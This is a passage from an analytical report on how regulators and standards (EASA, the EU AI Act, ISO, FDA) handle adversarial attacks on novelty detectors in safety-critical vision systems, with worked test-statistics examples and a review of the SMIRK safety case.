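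LM-13 applies to the trained model. A later objective, IMP-10, covers the version converted to run on the aircraft's hardware. For IMP-10, EASA again suggests rare conditions and out-of-distribution inputs but leaves out adversarial cases. That omission may be reasonable if the conversion barely changes the model, which EASA has a separate objective for checking.

The omission matters more for some purchased models. When a supplier delivers a finished model as a ready-to-run library, EASA exempts the applicant from LM-13, the objective that describes adversarial test cases, but not from IMP-10 or the three security objectives. A company that buys its novelty detector in this form could therefore test it on unfamiliar scenes without being specifically prompted to attack it.

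EASA also sets no perturbation budget. For ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise, it asks that tests use disturbances representative of the design domain. An attacker has no reason to stay within that range, so the applicant has to choose and justify a separate budget for attacks.

EASA knows of no protective measure that works in all cases, and it warns that an AI system's protection may degrade faster than that of conventional aviation technology. It therefore wants designers to aim for systems capable of "failing safely and securely" under unforeseen attacks. A fallback that starts only when the novelty detector rejects an input does not meet that aim.

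The security rules that EASA already applies to large aircraft and rotorcraft fit these attacks less well. They cover threats that can arise from "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with systems on the aircraft or on the ground. They clearly cover falsifying a camera's data stream, but it is less clear whether they cover painting a pattern beside a runway, since the attacker touches nothing electronic and the camera works as intended. EASA's description of evasion is broader and covers any attacker who manipulates the model's inputs, but it refers to "small perturbations", and a pattern on the ground need not be small.

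Two EU regulations, 2022/1645 and 2023/203, set binding information security requirements for approved aviation organisations. They govern how an organisation manages its risks, and EASA treats them as a complement to its own objectives for the AI system itself.

### EASA's objectives on the design domain

EASA's *Concept Paper* covers unfamiliar inputs separately, under explainability. Under Objective EXP-05, a system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the design domain "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". Because it includes distribution, the objective comes close to requiring a novelty detector.

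Suppose the design domain of a landing system covers distances of 300 metres to 5 kilometres from the runway, and visibility above 3 kilometres. An attacker alters each pixel of the camera image by up to 8/255. The true distance and visibility have not changed, so a check on those ranges passes. Only a check on the images themselves could detect the change, and the attacker can try to evade that check too.

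EASA says the system should also estimate its confidence in each output (EXP-04) and monitor whether that confidence is high enough (EXP-07). These checks help against ordinary errors, but one attack may defeat both the confidence estimate and the novelty score if they come from the same raw outputs. This happened when images designed to evade TriScore also evaded other scores.

The system should also record the results of this monitoring (EXP-08), and EASA wants recordings detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. If the monitor accepted an input it should have rejected, its own record would show nothing wrong, but investigators who had the original inputs could run them through a different detector. This objective would therefore help fill the gap in the record of real attacks.

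None of these monitoring objectives requires the applicant to test the monitor against an attacker. Applicants must also define much of what to monitor themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, observes that EASA makes the design domain central but gives developers no further guidance on defining it. The paper proposes a fixed, table-based format for documenting the domain. Testers need the domain defined to know which inputs the monitor should have refused in an attack.

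Two of EASA's restrictions would rule out some detectors. EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in use, which would probably exclude detectors that judge inputs by a growing memory bank, such as those Balachandran studied. It also limits unsupervised learning (learning without labelled examples), which many autoencoder detectors use, to components it classes as less critical. A developer who wanted to use such a detector to supervise a more critical function would have to agree a different basis with EASA or choose another kind of detector.

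### EASA's proposals of 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first step from objectives towards rules. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. That section sets requirements for high-risk systems, including robustness and cybersecurity.

The NPA is a proposal that would, on its own, supply only a general framework. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reported a three-month consultation and a plan for a second NPA in 2026, which would add the framework to the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work include Regulation 2023/203, one of the two regulations on information security, so EASA could connect organisations' security duties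 with the technical duties for AI systems.

Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent. General wording has advantages because a rule that prescribed adversarial training would soon look dated, and some detectors resist attack by other means. But it also makes it easier for a company to comply without testing its detector against attacks.

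EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper* on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also adds "advanced automation", where the user may be elsewhere or absent.

This last addition makes the detector more important. A pilot looking out of the cockpit window may notice that the system has misread the scene, even if its monitor raises no alert. A supervisor on the ground who relies on alerts from the aircraft would get no warning if the detector falsely accepted a novel input. If nobody is supervising the flight, the system also cannot hand control to a person when it detects a novel input, so it needs an automatic fallback.

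Issue 03 was not final by September 2026, when EASA (2026) still called it "proposed" in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The paper lists NPA 2025-07 among EASA's recent work but no second NPA. The list does not cover all of EASA's publications, but a second NPA would be an important step, and EASA would probably have mentioned it to other regulators.

The same paper suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including how the applicant will detect and manage "performance degradation, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour" in service. It makes sense to ask about drift and cyber threats together, because the monitor may be unable to tell an attack from a change in ordinary conditions. An authority could also use this question to ask how the monitor itself performs under attack.

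### The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft

Regulators often rely on industry standards for technical detail. Two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, are jointly drafting standard ARP6983/ED-324 for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic management. In August 2025, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, they aimed to publish it in June 2026. The target on EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page is now 31 December 2026.

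SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, places information security outside the scope of the draft standard's first edition, so that edition will do little for resistance to attack. The draft also covers only supervised learning that stops before deployment, and only systems of moderate criticality. Aviation grades criticality from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no safety effect, and the draft goes no higher than level C. Developers therefore could not use it for the functions where a fooled detector could do the most harm.

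The drafters have defensible reasons for starting small. Authorities have little experience with machine learning in aircraft, and a standard meant to settle every question at once would take even longer. But their measure of safety is not valid under attack. In their presentation, they call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". An error rate measured on ordinary inputs can be a good predictor of future errors on similar inputs, but it does not limit how many errors an attacker can cause. ODIN, for example, accepted few novel photographs until Sehwag and colleagues altered them.

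SAE and EUROCAE have recognised the omission. In July 2025, their joint committee approved a subgroup on information security, and EUROCAE lists a separate report on the subject, also due by the end of 2026. Because the report will assess security concerns rather than set out a process for developers, a developer could complete the process in the standard before any comparable security requirements exist.

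### The EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

Article 15 of the AI Act, which is binding law, covers accidents and attacks in neighbouring paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, explicitly including adversarial examples and model evasion.

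Neither paragraph requires a novelty detector. Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory introduction, comes closest by suggesting that a system could safely interrupt its operation when it leaves certain predetermined boundaries. This suggestion creates no duty, and it appears in the discussion of robustness rather than cybersecurity.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in water and electricity supply, and the later date to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, but the Act requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors.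 NPA 2025-07 is meant to do this for aircraft.

"Appropriate" resilience is too vague to test, so the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard to support paragraph 5: prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. They sent the draft out for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish the standard in January 2027. Following it is voluntary, but if the European Commission cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities will presume that a company that follows it meets the matching legal requirement.

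The draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling evasion. Another clause, on adversarial testing, covers the choice of attacks, the design of the tests and the attacker's assumed knowledge. Stating the assumed knowledge would be valuable because a test report without it could include TriScore's good results against attackers who ignored TriScore and omit its failure against one who knew how it worked.

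"Detect" here means noticing an attack, so a company could comply with this part of the standard by installing an attack detector such as RADAR and still have no protection against ordinary novel inputs.

The CEN-CENELEC (2026) draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation "compared to a typical or expected input" that makes the system behave very differently. This definition covers a familiar image altered until the detector rejects it, but it doesn't clearly cover a novel image altered until the detector accepts it, because the attacker did not start with a typical or expected input. Tests designed strictly by this definition would cover false rejection and joint attacks but might omit false acceptance. The draft can be read more broadly, since its scope also refers to any input designed to make the model err. The standards bodies could remove the doubt by adding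 an example.

CEN and CENELEC do not promise protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility suits novelty detection, where an independent sensor may protect a system better than a hardened novelty score. It also makes protection depend heavily on the quality of the justification and how closely someone checks it.

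### Road vehicles

International standards for road vehicles treat safety and security separately. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is not good enough, for example when a camera cannot read a dirty sign. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers throughout a vehicle's life. ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to analyse threats and manage the risks, but prescribes no particular technology.

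This division can be awkward to apply. A failure to read a stop sign falls under ISO 21448 if weather or careless graffiti changed the sign's appearance, but it is a security matter if somebody painted the same marks to deceive cars. The camera receives the same image in both cases, and the detector has to make the same decision. The safety and security teams might each assume that the other has tested for it, particularly if the security team thinks mainly of intrusions into the vehicle's computers.

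ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles, covering dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs from AI components, by systematic errors and by random hardware faults. A novelty detector can help guard against inadequate outputs. Deliberately altered inputs can also cause such outputs, so manufacturers need to decide which team will investigate that cause. All three standards are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a contract requires them.

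### Medical devices

U.S. law requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, that includes evasion, data poisoning and model theft among the threats specific to AI. The recommendations in FDA guidance of this kind are not binding.

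The FDA also recommended plans for monitoring a device's performance once it is in use. Such monitoring can show that a model has become less accurate over months, perhaps because a hospital has bought a new scanner. A novelty detector has to judge each input before anyone acts on the result, because an attacker who falsifies a single glucose reading can cause a patient to take unnecessary insulin before the next quarterly review of accuracy.

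### Where safety and security duties meet

The table sets out the answers to the four questions for the main texts, apart from EASA's two proposals.

| Text | Binding? | Names evasion attacks? | Requires detection outside the design domain? | Requires that detector to resist attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA *Concept Paper*, Issue 02 | No, but EASA can refer to it in a project | Yes | Yes, as an objective | Not as a separate duty |
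| ARP6983 / ED-324, 2025 draft | No | Security is out of scope | Open until publication | Security is out of scope |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | No, but a recital suggests stopping safely outside set boundaries | Not as a separate duty |
| prEN 18282, 2026 draft | No | Yes | Outside its focus on cybersecurity | No separate clause on novelty detectors |
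| ISO 21448 | No | Excludes cybersecurity threats | No specific detector | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | No | Leaves threats to the manufacturer's analysis | No | Only if that analysis calls for it |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | No | Yes | No, but recommends monitoring performance in use | Not as a separate duty |

Only EASA's *Concept Paper* clearly asks for both protection against evasion and monitoring of the design domain. Even there, the result depends on how the applicant classifies the monitor.

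Whether a monitor is tested against attack can depend on which objective a company uses it to meet. Suppose two companies build the same landing system with the same monitor. The first presents the monitor as its way of meeting EXP-05. It tests the monitor on snow, fog and unfamiliar runways, and separately attacks the network that finds the runway. It can report a result for every objective without having attacked the monitor. The second company lists the monitor under IS-02 as one of its protections against evasion. IS-03 then requires it to verify that this protection works, which it can hardly do without attacking the monitor.

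EASA could fairly argue that its general wording already covers the first company, because IS-01 applies to every AI-based system and subsystem, and a monitor is part of the system that contains it. A regulator cannot write a separate rule for every component, and objectives that describe outcomes leave room for better designs. An experienced assessor might well ask the first company for the missing test.

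That argument is weaker for simple monitors such as box monitors, which have no trained network of their own. A developer might treat a box monitor as conventional software and apply LM-13 only to the classifier, even though Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar's attacks got past such a monitor.

The gap can also distort the safety assessment. Suppose one landing in 10,000 presents a scene outside the design domain, and the monitor catches 80% of such scenes in ordinary tests. It would then miss one such scene in about every 50,000 landings, a rate the safety team might accept. If an attacker can create a scene that the monitor accepts nine times out of ten, the rate of misses also depends on how often someone attempts an attack. The security team may know this, but the figure in the safety assessment will stay wrong unless the two teams compare their assumptions about the monitor.

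EASA could close much of this gap with a short addition to the second NPA or the final Issue 03, stating that any monitor a safety assessment relies on counts as a security control under IS-03. The company could still choose the type of detector and the defence, but it would have to attack the monitor and report the result.

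## How an assessor could check the requirement

None of the regulatory texts sets a perturbation budget or a permitted failure rate for a novelty detector under attack. A company seeking approval therefore has to propose both, and an assessor has to judge whether they are reasonable and whether the evidence shows that the detector meets them. A camera system that detects other aircraft is a useful example because *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out much of its safety assessment. The report comes from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, the Swiss company that builds the system.

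### A requirement for a traffic detector

Daedalean's traffic detector has a 12-megapixel camera. Software cuts each image into 512 × 512-pixel tiles, a neural network marks any aircraft in each tile, and conventional tracking software links the marks from successive images. One version shows the results to a pilot, and another sends them to an autonomous flight computer. Both work only in daylight and good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground. They supplement existing collision-avoidance equipment, which detects only aircraft with compatible equipment.

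A novelty detector in this system would warn the pilot when the images stop resembling the training data, for instance because of haze, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar kind of aircraft. The requirement below is an invented example for the pilot's version. Neither EASA nor Daedalean has proposed it, and the figures are illustrative.

| Part of the requirement | Constructed value |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Owns an identical unit and knows its design, weights and thresholds, but cannot touch the unit in the aircraft or its data |
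| Physical budget | A printed pattern on up to a quarter of the visible surface of another aircraft or drone |
| Digital budget, for screening tests | A change of up to 4/255 to each colour value |
| False acceptance | No warning in at most 5% of attacked encounters with unfamiliar aircraft or drones |
| False rejection | A warning in at most 10% of attacked encounters with familiar aircraft, and at most one false warning per 100 flight hours without an attack |
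| Joint attack | An aircraft missed without a warning in at most 1% of attacked encounters |
| Response time | Warning within 3 seconds |
| Fallback | The display shows that traffic detection is unavailable, the other equipment keeps working, and the pilot relies on looking outside |

The requirement is measured in encounters, not images. An encounter lasts from the moment the other aircraft could first be visible until the two aircraft have passed each other.

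The attacker's access determines the physical budget. Somebody who could rewrite the camera's data could replace the whole image, so the project should protect the data link instead of relying on the detector. The digital tests are still worth running because they require few resources and their results can be compared with published research.

The response time depends on how fast two aircraft approach each other. At a closing speed of 120 metres per second, they get 360 metres closer during a three-second delay. If the pilot then needs 12 seconds to find and avoid the other aircraft, the problem must appear in the images while the aircraft are still at least 1,800 metres apart.

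The limit on ordinary false warnings is much stricter than the 5% that researchers usually allow. A system that gives an output every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so refusing 5% of familiar inputs would mean 180 refusals an hour. A limit of one false warning per 100 hours allows only one in 360,000 decisions. A detector that performs well at the usual research threshold may be far from meeting that limit.

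An assessor should examine the fallback because a false acceptance never triggers it. The only protection left is then a pilot who was looking outside anyway. Cima and colleagues assume in their hazard analysis that having the system does not make crews less alert. Trials with pilots could test that assumption, and if it is false, the requirement is unsafe.

### How a detector earns credit

In a safety analysis, engineers list the ways a function can fail, grade the consequences and then show that the serious failures are rare enough. A component earns credit if it makes a failure rarer or its consequences milder. Cima and colleagues grade the loss of traffic detection as follows:

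| Situation when the function is lost | Pilot's version | Autonomous version |
|---|---|---|
| Warning given, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| Warning given, aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| No warning, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| No warning, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The value of a warning is the difference between the upper and lower rows. By convention, a major failure on a large aircraft should occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one less than once in 10 million and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. Minor failures may occur more often. If a novelty detector turns a silent loss into an announced one, that loss may therefore occur more than a hundred times as often in the pilot's version. A false acceptance attack suppresses the warning when the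 pilot needs it, so the higher rate is no longer justified.

Cima and colleagues are cautious about giving such credit. They treat the novelty detector as a safety monitor that needs a statistical analysis similar to the main function's, including an estimate of how often the detector will miss novel data. They also say that the network, tracker and novelty detector together need a high assurance level, meaning a demanding development and checking process. They say that adding an outside monitor and a backup controller should not lower that level, but they leave open whether such an arrangement could earn credit in future.

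They give two reasons. A monitor that can recognise every unsafe situation may have to be as complex as the system it supervises, and therefore as hard to verify. Even a perfect monitor only detects that the system has failed, and does not make the system find aircraft. As an example of caution, they cite an automated taxiing system whose designers did not trust its novelty detector, an autoencoder, and did not use it to enforce safety.

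The credit also depends on a statistical guarantee that does not hold under attack. The guarantee in CoDANN II limits the average error over inputs drawn at random from the operating conditions, but an attacker chooses inputs because they cause errors.

### When two failures are not independent

Suppose the classifier misses an aircraft once in 100 cases, and the novelty detector misses a problem once in 100 cases. A safety analyst might multiply the two figures and conclude that both fail together once in 10,000 cases. The correct formula is

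P(both fail) = P(classifier fails) × P(detector fails, given that the classifier has failed).

The second factor equals 1 in 100 only if the detector is no more likely to fail when the classifier fails. This can be false even without an attacker. Suppose 1% of images are hazy, and each component fails, independently of the other, on half of the hazy images and 0.5% of the clear ones. Each then fails on about 1 in 100 images overall. But both fail on a quarter of the hazy images, so they fail together on about 1 in 400 images, 25 times the rate given by the multiplication.

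Even rare joint attacks can make the estimate wrong. If 90% of attacks succeed, which is within the range that adaptive attacks reached against TriScore, attacking one input in 9,000 would add one failure per 10,000 inputs and make the actual failure rate double the original estimate. Testing on ordinary images cannot reveal this, however many images are used.

The same mistake is possible with successive images. The tracker in CoDANN II can bridge a few images in which the network misses an aircraft. Suppose the tracker drops an aircraft after five misses in a row. If the network misses the aircraft in 10% of images, independently, the probability that it misses the aircraft in five given images in a row is 1 in 100,000. But a pattern painted on the other aircraft stays there from one image to the next. If the pattern raises the miss rate to 90%, the probability of five misses in a row is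 59%, even if the misses are otherwise independent.

Cima and colleagues say that filtering methods need errors to be uncorrelated, and that repeated errors are likely where training data are sparse or the task is hard. An assessor should therefore accept a multiplied probability only if the company has tested the two components together, on whole encounters and with an attack aimed at both.

### From threat analysis to attack tests

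The assessor's first piece of evidence is the threat analysis, which identifies who might attack, what they could reach and what they would gain. In the example, it has to justify why a drone's owner is a credible attacker and a maintenance worker with access to the data link is not, or else show how other controls stop that worker. The analysis can establish that the requirement covers the right attacks, but not that the detector withstands them.

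Next, the data and training records should show which inputs were used for training, setting the threshold and the final test, and that none was used for more than one purpose. They should also identify the version of the network that will fly. Cima and colleagues describe in detail the changes engineers make when they move a network from the training computer to aircraft hardware, such as storing its weights less precisely. An attack test on the original network is not direct evidence about the converted one.

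An assessor can use these records to check whether the same drones appear in both training and the test of unfamiliar objects. If they do, a good result may show only that the detector has memorized those drones. Even perfect records cannot show that the novel inputs are varied enough, because nobody can list everything a camera might capture.

A team with no stake in the result should run adaptive attack tests. The team needs the weights, the thresholds and enough time to develop attacks for this particular detector. It should first attack a deliberately weakened version to confirm that its search works, and it should report every attack it tried, including those that failed. For the physical budget, it has to print the patterns and photograph them in flight, or use a simulation whose images have been compared with real ones.

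A series of failed attacks supports a statistical claim, but a narrower one than companies may want to make.

### What a clean series of tests shows

If each trial has probability *p* of ending in a failure of the detector, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%. For 3,000 trials, the calculation gives

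1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

For large *n*, the answer is close to 3/*n*. The constructed requirement needs fewer trials. To show with 95% confidence that false acceptance is below 5%, the team needs 59 encounters with no failures, 93 with one, or 124 with two. For the 1% limit on joint attacks, it needs 299 encounters with no failures or 473 with one. The team should fix the number of encounters in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good would invalidate the stated confidence level.

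The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 100 images from each of 30 encounters. If the images from an encounter tend to succeed or fail together, the team effectively has 30 trials, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

Combining results from different attacks into one figure can also hide a weakness. Suppose the team uses ten attack methods with 300 trials each and finds no failures. The bound for all 3,000 trials together is 0.1%, but that applies to an attacker who picks one of the ten methods at random. A real attacker would pick the best one, and the bound for any single method is about 1%. The trials give no bound for methods the team did not try.

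These figures are far from aviation's targets. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion by testing alone would take about 3 billion trials without a failure, or about 5,700 years at one trial a minute. Engineers face the same difficulty with ordinary failures and usually deal with it by combining the failure rates of several components. That approach requires the components to fail independently, and a joint attack removes this independence.

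The units also differ, because an attack test gives failures per attack and the target is in failures per flight hour. If an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time and each success leads to a catastrophe, the system meets a target of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours only if attacks occur less than once in a million flight hours. Since that frequency is unknown and an attacker can change it at will, an assessor should treat the attack result as a measure of the detector's strength and leave it out of the calculation of random failure rates.

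### Certificates, forced failures and monitoring in service

A certificate can cover changes that the attack team didn't think of, and some of the simple checks in CoDANN II can be certified without extra work. Cima and colleagues suggest rejecting images whose average brightness or contrast is outside a set range. An attacker who can change each colour value by at most 4/255 can change the average brightness by at most 4/255. If the lower limit is 60/255 and a dark image has an average of 50/255, the attacker can raise it only to 54/255, so the check is certain to reject the image. The same reasoning works for contrast, measured as the standard deviation of the brightness values.

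But an unfamiliar drone in good light passes both checks without any attack. Cima and colleagues make the general point that when a detector reduces an image to a few numbers, abnormal numbers are evidence that the image is novel, but a novel image can also produce normal numbers. More complex detectors detect more but are harder to certify. With either kind of detector, a certificate for the digital budget does not cover the printed pattern in the example.

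The assessor also needs to know what happens when the detector fails. The team can find this out without designing an attack. In one series of system tests, engineers remove an aircraft from the traffic display and force the detector to report that everything is familiar. They then measure how often pilots in a simulator still see the other aircraft in time. In another series, they force the detector to refuse continuously and check that the pilot can fly safely without the system. These tests can establish that the whole aircraft tolerates a defeated detector, but they don't measure how easily someone could defeat it.

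For the autonomous version, the first series would probably show that the design is unacceptable unless another sensor can also find the aircraft. Cima and colleagues grade an unannounced loss in that version as catastrophic partly because they assume no help from other equipment or air traffic control.

After release, the company can count warnings, compare flight conditions with the training data and investigate unusual encounters. These checks are good at revealing mistaken assumptions about ordinary use but worse at revealing successful attacks. The system can show the pilot an enlarged picture of each aircraft it finds, so a false detection is easy to recognise, but a missed aircraft produces no picture. A year without a reported attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance. The company can strengthen that evidence by storing a random sample of accepted images and having people or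 a different detector examine them.

### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows how this kind of evidence fits together and what can be missing. It presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. A radar finds an object ahead, a neural network decides whether the camera shows a pedestrian, and an autoencoder checks whether the object resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the network finds a pedestrian and the autoencoder accepts the image.

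The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combine a development process with patterns for the safety argument. The process has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Together they produce 34 items of evidence. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), safety requirements in AMLAS are always based on performance and robustness. A team could therefore include resistance to attack as a robustness requirement when setting safety requirements, then test it during verification.

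Borg and colleagues did not do this. They say they left out security concerns because ISO 21448, which they used to set the system's safety requirements, excludes deliberate attacks. They gave security a low priority, and their robustness requirements cover things such as a pedestrian's pose, size and appearance. Their safety case therefore includes no argument that the novelty detector would withstand an attacker. That was reasonable for a demonstrator that they say nobody should use in a real vehicle, but a company that reused the safety case for a real car would have to add that argument.

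The case is otherwise careful in ways that an attack requirement could copy. Engineers from a company that took no part in training the network led the verification. They used pedestrians and objects that had appeared in neither training nor earlier tests. The novelty detector was also essential to the case, as these results for objects within 80 metres show:

| Result on the verification images | Without novelty detector | With novelty detector |
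|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| False detections per image (limit 0.1%) | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

SMIRK meets the limit on false detections only when its novelty detector is switched on. It then misses 14 times as many pedestrians, although the miss rate within 50 metres, 3.2%, is still below the permitted 7%. About 92% of the additional misses involved a construction worker, the only adult male figure in the verification images. He was a valid pedestrian, but the training data contained no construction workers, which may be why the autoencoder rejected him so often.

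An attacker could exploit such refusals. In SMIRK, a refusal suppresses braking, and the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" makes the system ignore the object from then on. A false rejection attack would need to succeed in only one image to stop the system from braking for that pedestrian, although the driver could still brake. Forcing the detector to refuse, as in the system tests described above, would have revealed this immediately.

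The evidence about novel objects is also thin. Borg and colleagues used only spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, and they acknowledge that the negative examples in their simulator have very little variety. The system tests included 13 scenarios with these shapes, each run once as planned and once with small random variations, but no attacks. The car never braked for a shape. Even if the 26 runs were independent random trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate of false braking would be about 11%.

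### The objection that there may be no attacker

Leaving attackers out can be a considered decision. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), an ETH Zurich master's thesis that appeared online in 2024, argues that attacks matter only where an adversary exists. Adversarial inputs are carefully constructed, so they should almost never arise by chance among ordinary images. Requiring every certified model to resist them would then burden systems that nobody has a reason to attack.

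Even where an adversary exists, Valentin argues against requiring defences and recommends restricting access to the model, its training data and its sensors. Formal guarantees usually cover a small region around each tested input, and for an image with many pixels these regions fill almost none of the space of possible inputs. If each value runs from 0 to 1 and the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.1, the region spans at most one-fifth of the range in each dimension. With ten dimensions, it fills at most about one ten-millionth of the space. The region's shape may also have little to do with what an attacker can do.

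He adds that the calculations are too slow for realistic networks. In a 2021 competition for verification tools, even a CIFAR-10 network ten to a thousand times smaller than usual was tested against changes of only 1/255. He thinks empirical defences could help, but sees no reasonable general requirement that a certifier could set for them.

The first part of his argument is sound and is the reason to begin with a threat analysis. A novelty detector that checks parts inside a locked factory may not need to resist printed patterns. The same reasoning supports a requirement wherever the analysis finds an attacker. Valentin himself calls attacks a substantial risk in safety-critical applications if a company cannot prevent access to the model and its data.

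Restricting access is harder when the product is for sale. In a summary of prevention strategies, Valentin classes an attack as feasible if someone can query the model and alter objects in the world. The owner of an identical traffic detector can do both. Keeping the weights secret slows the attack, but Sehwag and colleagues fooled a commercial service without seeing its internals.

His point about the size of the protected region is less persuasive. A certificate only needs to cover the images that an attacker can reach from a particular starting point, however small a share of the image space they occupy. The mismatch between mathematical budgets and real attacks is a stronger objection, as the printed pattern in the example shows. It justifies choosing the budget for each product and testing it physically, but not dropping the requirement.

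The difficulty of computing a proof also depends on which component needs it. ProoD certifies only a small discriminator, not the large classifier. The lack of a general requirement for empirical defences matters less if each project has to write its own requirement, specifying an attacker, an attack budget and permitted error rates that an assessor can challenge.

### What a later change does to the evidence

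An assessor approves evidence about a particular version of the system. If the company later changes the model or the threshold, some of that evidence no longer applies.

| Change after approval | Evidence that can stand | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New detector threshold | Threat analysis, training records, certified limits on scores | Error rates with and without attacks, false-warning rate, response time |
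| Separate detector added | Classifier's accuracy tests | Detector tests, joint attacks, system tests |
| Filter placed before the classifier | Threat analysis, records of the original data | Classifier accuracy, all attack tests, certificates, system tests |
| Retrained classifier | Threat analysis, tests with both components' outputs forced | Training records, classifier accuracy, joint attacks, and tests of any detector that uses its outputs |

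Checking a new threshold can take little extra work if the testers planned for it. Suppose a certificate proves that no attack can raise a novel input's score above 0.587. The proof holds at any threshold, so the input is still certain to be refused if the threshold drops from 0.7 to 0.6, but not if it drops to 0.55. Attack results are less reusable, because if the search stopped as soon as a score passed the old threshold, the results do not show whether it could have passed a higher one. Testers should therefore record the highest score each attack reached.

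Adding a defence late usually costs more because it invalidates evidence the company has already paid for. In the traffic example, adding a denoising filter after approval would mean repeating the classifier's ordinary tests and at least 299 joint-attack encounters, which a team that had included the filter from the start would have run only once. Adding a separate detector and leaving the classifier unchanged would invalidate less evidence. If the company is about to retrain the classifier anyway, it has to repeat most of the tests with or without a new defence, so adding one then may cost little extra.

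A design becomes hard to change once the assessor accepts the evidence, not once someone writes the first code. Borg and colleagues observe that engineers can rarely add safety to a complex system afterward. Yet Borg's team built prototypes before starting its formal safety process, and found that they sped up the later safety work. A team can likewise experiment with several novelty detectors before it fixes the requirement, as long as it fixes the requirement before the formal tests.

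Frequent updates make the problem worse. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes a planned version of SMIRK that would adapt to each car by retraining its networks every night. A human team could not repeat an adaptive attack campaign every morning for every car. The company would have to either automate the tests, which would then cover known attacks better than new ones, or keep the novelty detector and its inputs separate from the parts that change.

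Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a detector passes by chance. A detector whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If a company submits 14 such versions, each to a new test, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one that passed, and require a larger test after each failure.
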